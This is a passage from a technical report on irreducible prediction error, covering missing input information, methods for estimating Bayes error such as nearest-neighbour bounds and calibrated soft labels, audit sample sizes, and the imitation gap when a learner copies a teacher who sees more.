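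These errors are estimation error because they come from a finite sample. If the training data grew until every person appeared several times, the singleton rate would fall to zero, and a model that memorised the data could answer every question from the name alone. At the clinic, the error would stay at 30% even with a billion more patients, because the allergy isn't on record. Adding parameters helps with neither unseen birthdays nor the unrecorded allergy, so an engineer who notices only that larger models keep failing can mistake one problem for the other.

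If two equally prominent people share the name, the question is missing information, because no amount of data would show which birthday the user wants. Kalai and colleagues leave such cases out of their theorem. Their example is a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. They define errors by the prompt and the response alone, and suggest extending the framework to context the model doesn't receive but a judge of its answer could use.

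### Facts that someone could have recorded

Even a fact that is really missing from the input may be missing for a reason that people can change. The best evidence comes from the attempt to predict children's grades at 15 from records that end at age 9. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the contest, in which 160 teams tried to predict six life outcomes. The best entries did only slightly better than a simple benchmark, and the best result for grades was the R² of 0.19 mentioned earlier.

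Lundberg and colleagues then interviewed families to find out what the records had missed, holding 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 families. None of the children they chose had been in the winning algorithm's training data, and many had grades much better or worse than it had predicted. The person leading each interview didn't know the child's grades, which made it harder to steer the conversation towards a convenient explanation.

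They sort the causes of irreducible error into three kinds. One kind is events that happen after the records end. Bella had a stable childhood with two employed parents, but then her father died. By 15 she was fighting at school and struggling in class, and she eventually dropped out. Charles's grades fell during the term he spent in the basement, but he recovered after his mother sent him back upstairs. A survey at age 9 came too early to record either event, but a prediction made at 14 from newer records could have used the death of Bella's father.

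Other facts existed early enough to be used, but nobody asked about them. Lola's mother was involved in dangerous illegal activities, but a neighbour looked after Lola before school, and her grandparents gave her health insurance and an address in a better school district. Her grade average was 3.75, higher than the predicted 3.04. A survey could have measured this network of helpers, but the interviews didn't reveal a short list of extra questions that would have improved predictions for most children.

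The third cause is coarse measurement. At age 9, Hennessey was asked how close she felt to her mother and answered "not very close", the lowest of four options. In her interview she described physical fights and a mother who sometimes threw her out of the house. The survey had the right question but too few answer options, so her answer was recorded the same way as those of children whose mothers were merely distant. Her average was 1.25 instead of the predicted 2.71.

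These stories are persuasive, but they were put together after the event. To know how much moving to the basement affected Charles's grades, we would need to compare children who shared his record, some who also moved to the basement and some who didn't. With 12,942 features, probably no two children in the study share a record. The claim that Charles's record doesn't determine his grades therefore rests on imagining a child with identical answers who stayed upstairs, though it is hard to doubt that such a child could exist.

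A record may also contain information about events that happen after it ends. If Bella's father had already been ill when she was 9, the answer to a question about his health would have helped predict her later grades. So an event's date alone doesn't show that the input lacks information about it.

In the contest, Salganik and colleagues found that the size of an error depended strongly on which family a team was predicting and only weakly on the team's technique. Missing facts would produce this pattern, because no technique could account for a death in the family after age 9. But a shortage of cases could also produce it, because every team learned from the same small sample and different techniques could fail on the same unusual children.

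### What failed predictions cannot show

Yan and Rahal object to drawing any general limit from such failures. They argue that nobody can know whether better measurements, features and models would remove more errors, so nobody can know the highest possible accuracy or how far current predictions are from it. They point to newer data, such as administrative records and children's autobiographical essays, that have begun to allow much better predictions of social outcomes. They also note that predictability depends on what is being predicted, since it is easier to predict how someone will vote at the next election than three elections later.

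A model's failure to predict an outcome proves little about whether the outcome can be predicted. In *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans*, the best algorithm predicted individual lifespans from core sociodemographic features with an R² of only 0.013, and most of its predictions fell between ages 76 and 82. This doesn't show that nobody could ever predict lifespans better, since these features leave out a great deal that a doctor would want to know.

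Yan and Rahal argue that the failure of 160 teams to predict an outcome with these features doesn't show that the outcome is unpredictable. Their objection doesn't apply to claims about a fixed input, such as the claim that the clinic's records don't determine the right drug. When many cases share an input, researchers can even estimate the remaining error with methods that don't depend on having found the best model.

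### Three checks, in order

The first step is to write down the input exactly as the model receives it. Kalai and colleagues give the example of old language models that predicted each word from the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model receives only "out of", which doesn't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If "he" and "she" are equally common, it errs at least half the time. Kalai and colleagues count this as a poor model because they treat the whole sentence as the prompt, but for someone repairing the system, the pronoun is missing from the input. The same can happen today when software cuts off the beginning of a long document.

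It is also easy to conclude that a fact is missing from the input when the input determines it. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Language models receive text in chunks, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than letter by letter, but the chunks still determine the spelling. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, counts the single D correctly.

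The first check is to look for identical inputs with different correct answers. One such pair shows that the input is missing a fact needed to determine the answer. Labels can also differ because someone mistyped one, so it is worth determining the correct answers again. For written prompts, it is often easy to construct a pair by describing two users who would send the same prompt but need different replies. How much the missing fact harms the model's performance then depends on how often each situation occurs.

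In most other data, engineers have to settle for near matches. As the x-ray study shows, two images that look alike to a radiologist may differ in exactly the texture that reveals the fact, so looking alike to a person is a poor test. Finding no pairs doesn't prove that the input determines the output, either, because a dataset in which every record is unique has no pairs to find.

The next check is to train a separate model to predict the fact suspected to be missing from the input, using only that input, and test it on new cases. If the model does better than a guess based on the fact's overall frequency, the input contains at least some information about the fact. Gichoya and colleagues' tests are a good template. They compared the result with how well obvious traits predict the fact, then repeated the test on data from elsewhere. A positive result doesn't show that the original model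 uses the information.

Even if the separate model fails, the input may still determine the fact. The model would fail on unseen birthdays, for example, although the name determines them. In an earlier study, Jabbour and colleagues predicted race from 1,296 patients' x-rays with an AUC of only 0.66. That result alone would suggest that x-rays contain little information about race. Gichoya and colleagues suspect that the score was low because of the method, which reused networks trained on other collections and adjusted only their last layers.

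The last check is to retrain the original model with the fact as an extra input and compare its error on new cases with and without the fact. As in the bridge example, this works only if the labels already reflect the fact. Even then, the error may fall either because the input lacked the fact, as when the allergy is added to the clinic's records, or because the model had never learned it, as when the birthday is added to a question.

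Repeating the comparison with more training data distinguishes the two. The benefit of adding the allergy stays the same, while the benefit of adding the birthday shrinks as the data cover more names. The table shows the expected results in three simple cases.

| Case | Same input, different right answers? | Can a model predict the fact from the input? | Does adding the fact reduce the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
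| Allergy absent from the record | Yes | No | Yes, however much training data there is |
| Allergy revealed by a medicine that only allergic patients take | No | Yes | Not once the model has learned the link |
| Birthday of someone the training data never mention | No | No | Yes, but less as the data cover more people |

*Algorithm-agnostic significance testing in supervised learning with multimodal data* applies a formal version of the last check to one of the x-ray collections. It tests whether race helps to predict a build-up of fluid around the lungs when the x-ray, age and sex are already available. Both tests rejected the hypothesis that race adds nothing, with P-values below one in a million, even though networks can identify race from x-rays very well.

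This may mean that the x-ray leaves part of race undetermined, that the method didn't extract everything the x-ray contains, or that the recorded diagnoses vary with race for reasons unrelated to the image. You can't tell from a P-value which explanation is right, and it doesn't measure how much knowing race improves the predictions. With 53,000 patients, even a very small improvement can be statistically significant. An engineer deciding whether to collect a fact needs to know how much it reduces error on new cases.

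## Estimating the error that no model can remove

An engineer whose model gets 10% of new cases wrong wants to know how many of those mistakes a better model could avoid. The test error only sets an upper limit on the irreducible error, because the best possible rule does at least as well as her model. The irreducible error could be anywhere from zero to 10%.

Several methods narrow this range, but each either needs more than the usual single label per case or makes an assumption about the data. They also measure error against the recorded labels, and that error can be very different from error on the intended output.

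### When many cases share an input

The irreducible error is easiest to estimate when the data contain each input many times. An engineer can then build a lookup table that pairs each distinct input with the average output of its training cases, and measure the table's error on new cases. With unlimited data, this error equals the irreducible error.

Fudenberg and colleagues use such tables to measure what they call a model's completeness, the share of the achievable improvement that the model attains:

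completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − irreducible error).

The naive error comes from a simple rule, such as guessing at random. In one example, 179 students in Zurich stated the lowest sure payment that they would prefer to each of 50 lotteries. The input consists of a lottery's two prizes and the probability of the first. The naive rule here, that people value a lottery at its average payout, has a mean squared error of 103.81. Cumulative prospect theory, an economic model of how people distort probabilities and treat gains and losses differently, has an error of 67.38. This is close to the table's error of 65.58. The theory's completeness is therefore (103.81 − 67.38)/(103.81 − 65.58), or 95%.

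Most of the remaining error comes from students valuing the same lottery differently, and the input doesn't identify the student. A better theory based on the same three numbers could reduce the error by less than two units. When Fudenberg and colleagues sorted people into three groups by their answers to five of the lotteries, the table's error was 55.45. They measured this on a different selection of people and lotteries, so the comparison with 65.58 is only rough, but it suggests that information about the person would reduce the error more than a better theory would.

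In another of their examples, by contrast, a better model could capture much more of the pattern in the input. They asked people to make up sequences of eight coin flips that would pass as random, then tried to predict the last flip from the first seven. Always predicting a 50% chance of heads has an error of 0.25, the best existing theory has an error of 0.2492, and the table has an error of 0.2441. The theory is therefore only 14% complete, and its error alone would understate how well the first seven flips can predict the eighth.

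The table has its own estimation error. Averaging over n training cases adds roughly 1/n of the irreducible error to the table's measured error. When Fudenberg and colleagues used a tenth of the coin-flip data, which leaves about 15 training sequences per row, the table's error was 0.2592, worse than always predicting 50%. With all the data, each row has about 155 training sequences. The same 1/n correction lowers the estimate of the irreducible error from 0.2441 to about 0.2425, and the theory's completeness from 14% to about 11%. A table built from too little data overstates the irreducible error, which makes the model look closer to the best achievable error than it is.

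The score also depends on which cases the researchers chose. All 50 lotteries had two outcomes, and prospect theory might do worse on more complicated ones. A model can also score well because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang therefore pair completeness with "restrictiveness", which measures how badly a model fits made-up data. Restrictiveness matters a great deal to someone testing a theory, but much less to someone who only wants to know whether any model could predict better from the same inputs.

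Tables can't estimate this error when almost every input is unique, so the R² of 0.19 for children's grades can't be turned into a completeness score. Fudenberg and colleagues note that the best achievable R² can't be inferred from an existing model's R².

### Using the nearest case instead

If no other case has the same input, the most similar one may be close enough to use instead. The nearest-neighbour rule gives each new case the label of the most similar training case. Its error, R_NN, can help estimate the Bayes error, R*.

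Suppose there are two possible labels, and let r be the share of the less common label among cases with a given input. The best rule errs on a share r of these cases. With unlimited data, the nearest neighbour has practically the same input, so its label is an independent draw with the same probabilities. The nearest-neighbour rule errs when the two labels differ, which happens with probability 2r(1 − r). Averaging over all inputs gives

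R_NN = E[2r(1 − r)] = 2R* − 2E[r²].

The average of r² is at least the square of the average, (R*)², so R_NN is at most 2R* − 2(R*)². And because r is never more than one half, 2r(1 − r) is never less than r. Together these give the bounds that Thomas Cover and Peter Hart published in 1967:

R* ≤ R_NN ≤ 2R*(1 − R*).

An engineer who knows R_NN can use the bounds to find a range for R*. If R_NN is 0.10, then R* is at most 0.10. It must also satisfy 2R*(1 − R*) ≥ 0.10, which means R* is at least (1 − √(1 − 0.2))/2, or about 0.053. So a better model might remove almost half of the nearest-neighbour rule's errors, or none of them.

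Where R* falls in this range depends on how the uncertainty is spread across inputs. It is 0.053 if every input is equally uncertain, and 0.10 if, for example, either label is equally likely for a fifth of the inputs and the labels of the rest are certain. At the clinic, where 30% of patients with identical records need drug B, every input is equally uncertain. Copying another patient's label is wrong 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the time, and the lower bound calculated from that rate equals the true R*, 30%.

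Cover and Hart made the strong assumption of unlimited data. They also required the label probabilities to vary smoothly with the input, in a sense that *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification* (2014) describes. Later proofs removed the smoothness condition but still assumed an unlimited sample. For a finite sample, *Bounds on the Classification Error of the Nearest Neighbor Rule* needs an extra term in its upper bound on the nearest neighbor rule's error.

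In practice, the upper limit on R* is therefore much safer than the lower one. If the rule errs on 10% of cases with the available data but would err on only 6% with unlimited data, R* could be as low as 3.1%, well below the 5.3% that the formula gives. The problem is worst when similar inputs have unrelated outputs, as with names and birthdays.

### Why no method works for all data

Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999) proved in *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation* that no estimator of this error can come with a guarantee, such as "within two percentage points after 100,000 cases", that holds for every distribution. An estimator may still approach the right answer eventually, but nobody can say how soon without assuming something about the data.

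For example, suppose each input is an identity number drawn at random from a list of a billion, and we have 1,000 labelled cases. The chance that any number appears twice is about one in 2,000. If somebody flipped a coin once for each number on the list and recorded the result as its label, the number determines the label and the Bayes error is zero. If somebody instead flips a new coin for every case, the Bayes error is 50%. Unless a number repeats, the data look the same either way, with 1,000 different numbers and random labels. Any estimator will therefore give much the same answer in both situations and be wrong by about 25 percentage points or more in at least one of them. A larger sample would help with this list, but the problem would return with a longer list.

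Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues (2003) state in *The estimation problem of minimum mean squared error* that under squared loss, too, no estimate of the lowest possible error converges quickly for all distributions. They then study estimators for data in which the average output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Learning has the same limit. According to Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996), in *Slow Rates of Convergence*, no classification rule approaches the Bayes error at a specified rate for all distributions.

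Estimation can still be useful despite these results, because real data usually have more structure than a list of random numbers. But any estimate of irreducible error depends on assumptions that are worth identifying.

### Asking how uncertain the label is

We could easily tell apart the two worlds with identity numbers if we saw each number's label several times. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, build an estimator on this idea. It uses soft labels, which give the probability of a class instead of naming one. If c is the probability of the first of two classes, the estimate is the average of min(c, 1 − c) over the sample. This is the Bayes error formula with a sample in place of all cases.

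For example, suppose four images have soft labels of 0.9, 0.6, 1.0 and 0.5. The best rule's chances of error are 0.1, 0.4, 0 and 0.5, and the estimate is their average, 0.25.

The method doesn't train a model or use the images. If the soft labels are exactly right, the estimate is correct on average, and with probability at least 1 − δ it is within √(ln(2/δ)/(8n)) of the Bayes error, where n is the number of cases. For 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, this margin is 0.7 percentage points. The complexity of the input makes no difference. This doesn't contradict the result of Antos and colleagues, because a soft label contains much more information than an ordinary one.

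Nobody observes exact probabilities, so researchers usually ask many people to label each case and use the proportions. This biases the estimate downwards. With one labeller per case, every proportion is 0 or 1, so the estimate is zero whatever the true error. If people are evenly split on a case, two labellers will agree half the time, so the case contributes 0.25 on average when it should contribute 0.5.

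Ishida and colleagues collected about 67 labels for each of the 10,000 test images in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes. They put shirts, dresses, coats and similar items in one class and everything else in another. They estimated the Bayes error at 3.48%. A standard network, tested against labels drawn at random from the labellers' answers, had an error of 3.85%, so a better network could remove at most about a tenth of these errors.

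They also applied the method to papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. They converted the reviewers' average scores into probabilities of acceptance by fitting a curve to the actual decisions. The estimated error ranged from 6.8% for 2017 to 9.6% for 2022, and was 8.0% for 2023.

These percentages estimate how often the best guess from the reviewers' scores would differ from the conference's decision, not how well the reviewers judged the papers. If the organisers had accepted every paper above a fixed score and rejected the rest, the true figure would be zero, even if the reviewers had scored the bad papers higher than the good ones.

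Soft labels also have to reflect only the information the model receives. Ishida and colleagues suggest that a hospital could use its doctors' confidence in their diagnoses, without storing any patient data. But some of what doctors learn by examining patients may never reach the record. At the clinic, doctors who know about the allergies would be certain about every patient, so the estimated error would be zero, while a model working from the records can't get below 30%. The estimator never uses the inputs, so it can't detect the mismatch.

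### A Vision Transformer that did too well

The opposite mismatch occurred with CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images of animals and vehicles. Around 50 people had labelled each of its 10,000 test images, so Ishida and colleagues could estimate the Bayes error for four ways of dividing the images into two classes. In all four, a Vision Transformer, a type of image-recognition network, had a test error below the estimate. No classifier can have a test error below the true Bayes error, except by chance in the test sample.

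Ishida and colleagues first suspected that the network had in effect learned the test set. They tested it on a version of the test set without duplicates of training images, and then on a newly collected test set. The network's error rose but stayed below the estimate.

The explanation is that the original labels and the soft labels were made differently. The makers of CIFAR-10 searched the internet for words such as "cat", shrank the images they found to 32 × 32 pixels, and then had people filter out mistakes. The people who supplied the soft labels saw only the shrunken images and had to choose among ten classes, so they were often unsure about images whose original labels were quite reliable. When Ishida and colleagues tested the network against labels drawn from these people's answers, its error was about equal to the estimate or slightly above it.

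The network also received the small pictures, so their size alone can't explain its success. The small pictures must contain evidence about the original label that people can't easily use, much as x-rays contain evidence of race that radiologists can't see. The labellers' disagreement measured how hard the pictures are for people, not how much the pictures leave undetermined.

*Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) examines this failure. The network's test error in separating animals from everything else was 0.0005, or five images in 10,000. The paper first shows that too few labellers can't explain the failure, because a limited number of labellers can only lower the estimate on average, and the CIFAR-10 estimate was too high. It also tightens the limit on this downward bias. For 50 labellers per image,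 the old limit was 0.557, which is useless because a Bayes error with two classes can't exceed 0.5. The new limit is 0.00276 if the Bayes error is no higher than the network's error, but that is still more than five times the network's error.

### Correcting the soft labels

Ushio and colleagues propose correcting distorted soft labels with one ordinary label per case from the process the engineer cares about, such as the original CIFAR-10 labels. Their method, isotonic calibration, has three steps.

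1. Sort the cases by their soft labels, from lowest to highest.
2. Replace the soft labels with the sequence of probabilities that is closest to the ordinary labels in squared error and never decreases along the sorted list.
3. Average min(c, 1 − c) over the new probabilities.

Suppose the shares of people who called six images animals are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Using these shares directly gives an estimate of 0.30. Now suppose only the third, fifth and sixth images were originally labeled as animals. The labels of the third and fourth images are in the wrong order, so the method averages them. The new probabilities are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, and the estimate falls to about 0.17. Six images are far too few for a real estimate, but the example shows how the method removes doubt that the original labels don't support.

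The method's guarantee requires the distorted soft labels to put the cases in the right order. People may be far too unsure about every image as long as they are more confident about the clearer ones. Under this assumption, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within

C(n^(−1/3) + √(ln(1/δ)/n))

of the Bayes error, where C is a constant. The paper doesn't give its value, so the guarantee says how fast the estimate improves but not how good it is for a particular sample. Halving the first term takes eight times as many cases. If the soft labels are also noisy, the bound has a further term in proportion to the noise. For proportions among 50 labellers the noise can be as high as 0.07, and adding more images doesn't reduce this term.

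Calibrated soft labels can still give a wrong estimate of the Bayes error if they don't rank cases correctly by their probability of belonging to the class. A set of soft labels is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the cases with a soft label of 0.7 belong to the class. If the input perfectly separates two equally common classes but every case has a soft label of 0.5, the labels are calibrated, because half the cases belong to each class. The estimated Bayes error is then 50%, although the true value is zero.

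For a more realistic example, suppose the clinic's model receives a blood test that reveals the allergy, but the labellers don't see the test. They will give all patients the same soft label, and isotonic calibration will then return 30% for everyone. That is the irreducible error for someone with only the information the labellers have, but the model's irreducible error is zero.

On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, the uncorrected soft labels severely overestimated the Bayes error, and most of the calibration methods Ushio and colleagues tried gave far more plausible figures. Nobody knows the true Bayes error of these datasets, so the researchers also checked how each estimate responded to a known change. If an experimenter replaces 20% of the labels with coin flips, a Bayes error of 1% must rise to 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 1% = 10.8%. A penalty score measures how far an estimator's estimates fall outside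 the range that such a calculation allows, averaged over all amounts of added noise.

Isotonic calibration had a penalty of 0.0031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0024 on Fashion-MNIST. Beta calibration, which assumes the distortion follows a particular formula, had penalties of 0.024 and 0.088. Platt scaling, an older method that fits a logistic curve, did about as well as isotonic calibration, although it lacks the guarantee. In simulations without labelling noise, the estimates were almost indistinguishable from the truth when fewer than 2.5% of pairs were in the wrong order.

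### The recorded label and the intended output

A perfect estimate of the irreducible error on the label can still be far from the model's error on the goal. In the bridge example, the inspector's label is the visible condition, which the model also receives as input. A lookup table therefore predicts the label perfectly, nearest neighbours with the same input have the same label, and fifty inspectors with the same view would agree about every bridge. Every method above estimates the irreducible error as zero, but the model's mean squared error on the bridges' true safety is 2.

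The completeness score is just as misleading. On the labels, a naive rule that always outputs 0 has an error of 1 and the model has an error of 0, so the model is 100% complete. On true safety, the naive rule's error is 3, the model's is 2, and the lowest error possible with the model's input is 1. The model is only 50% complete on this measure because it ignores the strain log.

The estimate can also be too high. Suppose the clinic's records now include the blood test, so that they determine the right drug, but a clerk enters the wrong drug as the label for a random 5% of patients. The irreducible error measured against those labels is 5%, even though a model could predict the right drug for every patient. An engineer who took the 5% as evidence of a missing fact would wrongly conclude that the records need more information.

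Agreement among labellers is weak evidence that the labels are right, because people who lack the same fact will often agree even when they are wrong. Asking more such people then only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

### Auditing a small sample

Finding the right output for every training case is usually too expensive, but measuring error on the goal takes far fewer cases. The engineer draws a random sample of the cases the model will face, has someone use all the relevant facts to establish the right output for each, and averages the model's error. At the clinic, this could mean testing a few hundred patients for the allergy.

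The audit sample has to be random. If the engineer audits only the cases that reviewers flagged, she will miss the errors that matter most for this estimate, because a reviewer who can't see a fact won't flag the cases where it changes the answer. The auditor should also decide on the right output before seeing the model's.

The necessary sample size follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which Ishida and colleagues use for their own bounds. If each case's error lies between 0 and 1, the chance that the sample average of n cases misses the true average by ε or more is at most 2exp(−2nε²). To keep this chance below δ, the audit needs

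n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

For a margin of five percentage points and 95% confidence, this gives 738 cases. The formula is conservative because it holds for any error rate. If the engineer expects an error rate near 30%, the usual normal approximation gives fewer than half as many cases.

| Margin of error at 95% confidence | Cases needed, whatever the error rate | Cases needed if the error rate is about 30% |
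|---|---|---|
| ±10 percentage points | 185 | 81 |
| ±5 percentage points | 738 | 323 |
| ±2 percentage points | 4,612 | 2,017 |
| ±1 percentage point | 18,445 | 8,068 |

These numbers don't depend on the size of the model or the number of features, and they hardly depend on whether the clinic has ten thousand patients or ten million. They rise quickly with the precision required, since halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases.

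Detecting a serious problem takes far fewer load tests than measuring its size. The model's output is wrong by 2 on half of the bridges, so the chance that ten random load tests all agree with the model is 1 in 1,024. The squared errors are either 0 or 4, a range four times as wide as 0 to 1, so the formula requires 16 times as many tests for the same margin. The engineer needs 119 load tests to show with 95% confidence that the average squared error is between 1.5 and 2.5.

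Ruling out rare errors is harder. If an audit of 299 random cases finds no mistakes, the engineer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. For a potentially fatal allergy that affects one patient in 10,000, she would need about 30,000 cases without a mistake to show with the same confidence that the error rate is below one in 10,000. It would be better to look for allergic patients directly.

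The audit measures the model's total error on the goal, which includes errors that a better model or better labels could remove. The engineer estimates the part that no model can remove by applying the lookup-table idea to the audited outputs. The bridges have four combinations of visible condition and strain log, so 120 load tests give about 30 tests per combination. The average variance of true safety within a combination estimates the missing-information error, which is 1.

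When almost every audited case has a different input, this split needs many more cases or one of the assumptions described above. The engineer can train a model on some of the audited cases and test it on the rest. The model's error on the test cases is an upper limit on the missing-information error, although that limit may be far too high if the model was trained on only a few hundred cases. Asking several auditors about each case doesn't help, because auditors who have the full facts will all give the same answer, and the variation that matters is between cases that look the same to the model.

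## Predicting what a model learns when its teachers know more than it does

The doctors at a clinic know which patients are allergic, but the records don't show it. A model trained on their prescriptions learns that, among patients with the same record, 70% get drug A and 30% get drug B. If the model then prescribes at random in those proportions, it uses a prediction of the doctors' choices as a rule for making its own, and does worse than if it always gave A. This mistake can do far more harm when a model takes many actions in a row.

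### Copying a demonstrator who sees more

Imitation learning trains a model on an expert's demonstrations. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes the most direct form, behavioural cloning, as replicating the desired behaviour without first inferring the expert's goal. One of the earliest successes was ALVINN, a small neural network that learned to steer a vehicle from images and drove it across North America.

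The teacher often has information that the learner will lack. In simulated navigation, the teacher is commonly a program that computes the shortest path from the whole map, while the learner sees only what is around it. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the resulting difference between teacher and learner the imitation gap. In this report, the term means the loss that this difference causes.

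They prove that the learner ends up with the teacher's behaviour averaged over whatever the learner can't see. Let π(a | S) be the probability that the teacher takes action a in state S, and q(a | X) the probability that the learner takes it given its input X. Training minimises the cross-entropy −Σ π(a | S) log q(a | X), averaged over states. States with the same input share the same q, so for each input the average loss is

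−Σ E[π(a | S) | X] log q(a | X).

Cross-entropy is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal, so the best q(a | X) is E[π(a | S) | X]. The proof allows the learner to be any function of its input, so using a larger network would not change this optimum.

Weihs and colleagues illustrate this with 1D-Lighthouse, a corridor of squares numbered from −N to N. The learner starts in the middle, and the goal is equally likely to be at either end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. The learner remembers its past but can see only i squares in each direction.

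Until the learner sees an end, its observations leave the goal equally likely to be on the left or the right. The teacher's average behaviour is therefore an even mix of left and right, so the learner takes each step at random. Once it sees an end, it knows where the goal is and copies the teacher perfectly.

A learner with the same eyesight could do much better by picking a direction, walking until the end is in view, and turning back if the goal isn't there. That takes N − i steps to see an end, whereas a random walk takes (N − i)² on average. From there the goal is i steps away if the learner chose the right end and 2N − i if it didn't, which averages N. The expected number of steps is therefore:

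| Walker | Formula | N = 10, i = 1 | N = 100, i = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, who knows where the goal is | N | 10 | 100 |
| Best policy for what the learner sees | 2N − i | 19 | 199 |
| Learner that copies the teacher | (N − i)² + N | 91 | 9,901 |

In the short corridor, the copying learner takes 81 more steps than the teacher. Nine of those steps are due to not knowing where the goal is, and the other 72 are due to copying.

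The accounting for single predictions doesn't capture those 72 steps. If the intended output in each state is the step towards the goal, the teacher's labels are exactly right and target error is zero. But people want a learner that can't see the goal to go and look for it, which the teacher never demonstrates because it doesn't need to look.

Always taking the likelier step works at the clinic, but it isn't a reliable fix here. The two directions are equally likely, so small learning errors determine which one the learner favours. If it favours right on one square and left on the next, it may walk back and forth indefinitely.

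In another of their examples, Poisoned Doors, the learner's best action doesn't appear in the average. One of four doors has a combination lock and always gives a reward of 1. Of the three unlocked doors, one gives 2 and the others give −2, and the position of the good door changes each time. The teacher knows where it is and opens it. A learner that copies the teacher picks one of the unlocked doors at random and gets (2 − 2 − 2)/3, or about −0.67, on average. It never tries the lock because the teacher never does, although opening the locked door is the best choice for a learner that doesn't know where the good door is.

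### How large the gap is in experiments

The most direct evidence comes from a two-dimensional version of the corridor. Weihs and colleagues varied how many squares the learner and its teacher could each see, and trained 25 learners for each combination. A learner did almost as well as its view allowed when its teacher had the same view, but much worse when the teacher could see even slightly more. The largest differences didn't always produce the worst learners, however, so the size of the difference doesn't by itself predict how much worse the learner will do.

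They also compared ordinary training methods with their own, ADVISOR, which mixes imitation with reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards). ADVISOR trains an auxiliary policy only to predict the teacher's actions from the learner's input. The learner imitates the teacher where this policy predicts well and relies more on its own rewards where it doesn't.

On Poisoned Doors, pure imitation scored −0.59, close to the −0.67 expected from the averaging argument. Pure reinforcement learning scored 0, the score for choosing the locked door and entering the wrong code. The code had ten digits with three possible values each, so there were 59,049 codes to try. Combinations of imitation and reinforcement learning scored −0.17 at best, and ADVISOR scored the maximum of 1.

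In one of the harder tasks, the learner had to cross a grid of lava in the dark and could turn on the lights with a single action. The teacher knew the way with or without light, so it never turned them on. ADVISOR scored 0.8 out of 1, and every other method scored 0. Pure imitation scored 0.88 when the grid was not dark, so the learner could handle the lava itself.

Weihs and colleagues built several of these tasks to have an imitation gap, so the scores don't measure how common the problem is elsewhere. Standard navigation tests in realistic simulated buildings are a fairer check. When the learner had to find a given type of object, pure imitation succeeded in 13.6% of trials, against 31.6% for pure reinforcement learning and 29.9% for ADVISOR. When it had to reach a given position, the figures were 76.7%, 79.0% and 88.2%. In the object task, both methods that used expert demonstrations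 did worse than reinforcement learning alone. These comparisons can't isolate the imitation gap as the cause, because imitation has other weaknesses. For instance, a learner that makes one mistake may end up in a situation that no demonstration covers.

### When a hidden cause does no harm

Some unseen influences on a demonstrator are harmless. For example, a driver might accelerate a little whenever she likes the song on the radio. Traffic records don't show what is playing, so a learner that copies her from them accelerates equally often but at random. If the song doesn't otherwise affect how well the drive goes, the learner's results will be the same as hers on average.

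*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) turns this intuition into a three-step test. The test needs a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. The diagram includes causes that nobody recorded, and the reward can be unrecorded too.

1. Remove the arrows that leave the action.
2. Look for a set of the learner's inputs that blocks every remaining path between the action and the reward. Including a variable blocks a path on which it is a link in a chain or a common cause. A common effect works the other way round, blocking its path unless the set includes it or something it influences.
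3. If such a set exists, copy how the demonstrator's action depends on those inputs, and ignore the rest.

The learner then gets the same distribution of rewards as the demonstrator, however strong the causes in the diagram are. If there is no such set, the diagram alone can't guarantee that any policy computed from the records will match the demonstrator.

Their main example fails the test. Drones film cars on a highway and record positions and speeds, but not the tail light of the car in front. The light affects both how the driver behind it reacts and how good her reaction is, so a path runs from her action back to the light and on to the reward. Nothing the drones record blocks that path.

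Zhang and colleagues give a version in which every quantity is 0 or 1. The right action depends on a hidden coin flip. The driver can work out the flip by combining the tail light with the other records, so she always earns a reward of 1. A learner that copies her from the drone's records earns 0.5 on average, and no other policy based on those records can do better, because the records contain no information about the coin. All of the loss here is due to missing information, whereas most of the loss in the corridor came from copying.

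The case passes if we remove the arrow from the tail light to the reward. The driver still reacts to the light, but, like the song on the radio, it affects the outcome only through that reaction. The recorded positions and speeds then block every remaining path, so copying the driver based on them is enough.

The test can also reject an extra input. In one experiment, the records included the speed of the car in front and the braking of a car to the left. The left car's driver responded to the tail light and to the weather, which nobody recorded and which also affected the reward. Copying from the front car's speed alone reproduced the demonstrator's rewards almost exactly, with a distance of 0.0018 between the two distributions, compared with 0.29 when copying from both inputs.

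The left car's braking does this harm because both the light and the weather affect it. If the left car brakes while the light is off, bad weather is more likely to be the reason. Among moments when that car brakes, the demonstrator's reaction to the light is therefore correlated with the weather. The learner copies how often she takes each action at such moments, but its own choices are not correlated with the weather. Extra information can therefore make a copied rule worse, although it never makes the best possible rule worse.

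When the test fails, the recorded data sometimes still contain enough information to match the demonstrator. For example, if the action affects the reward only through a recorded quantity, the learner can look for a policy that gives that quantity the same distribution as in the demonstrations. In an experiment with images of handwritten digits, this method came within 0.06 of the demonstrator's rewards, compared with 0.19 for plain copying.

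The test relies on a diagram that someone has to draw, and a missing arrow can make a case that should fail appear to pass. The test also checks only whether the learner can match the teacher. The corridor fails the test because the goal's position affects both the teacher's steps and the reward, yet a learner that searches for the goal needs only 19 steps, compared with the teacher's 10.

### Letting history supply the missing fact

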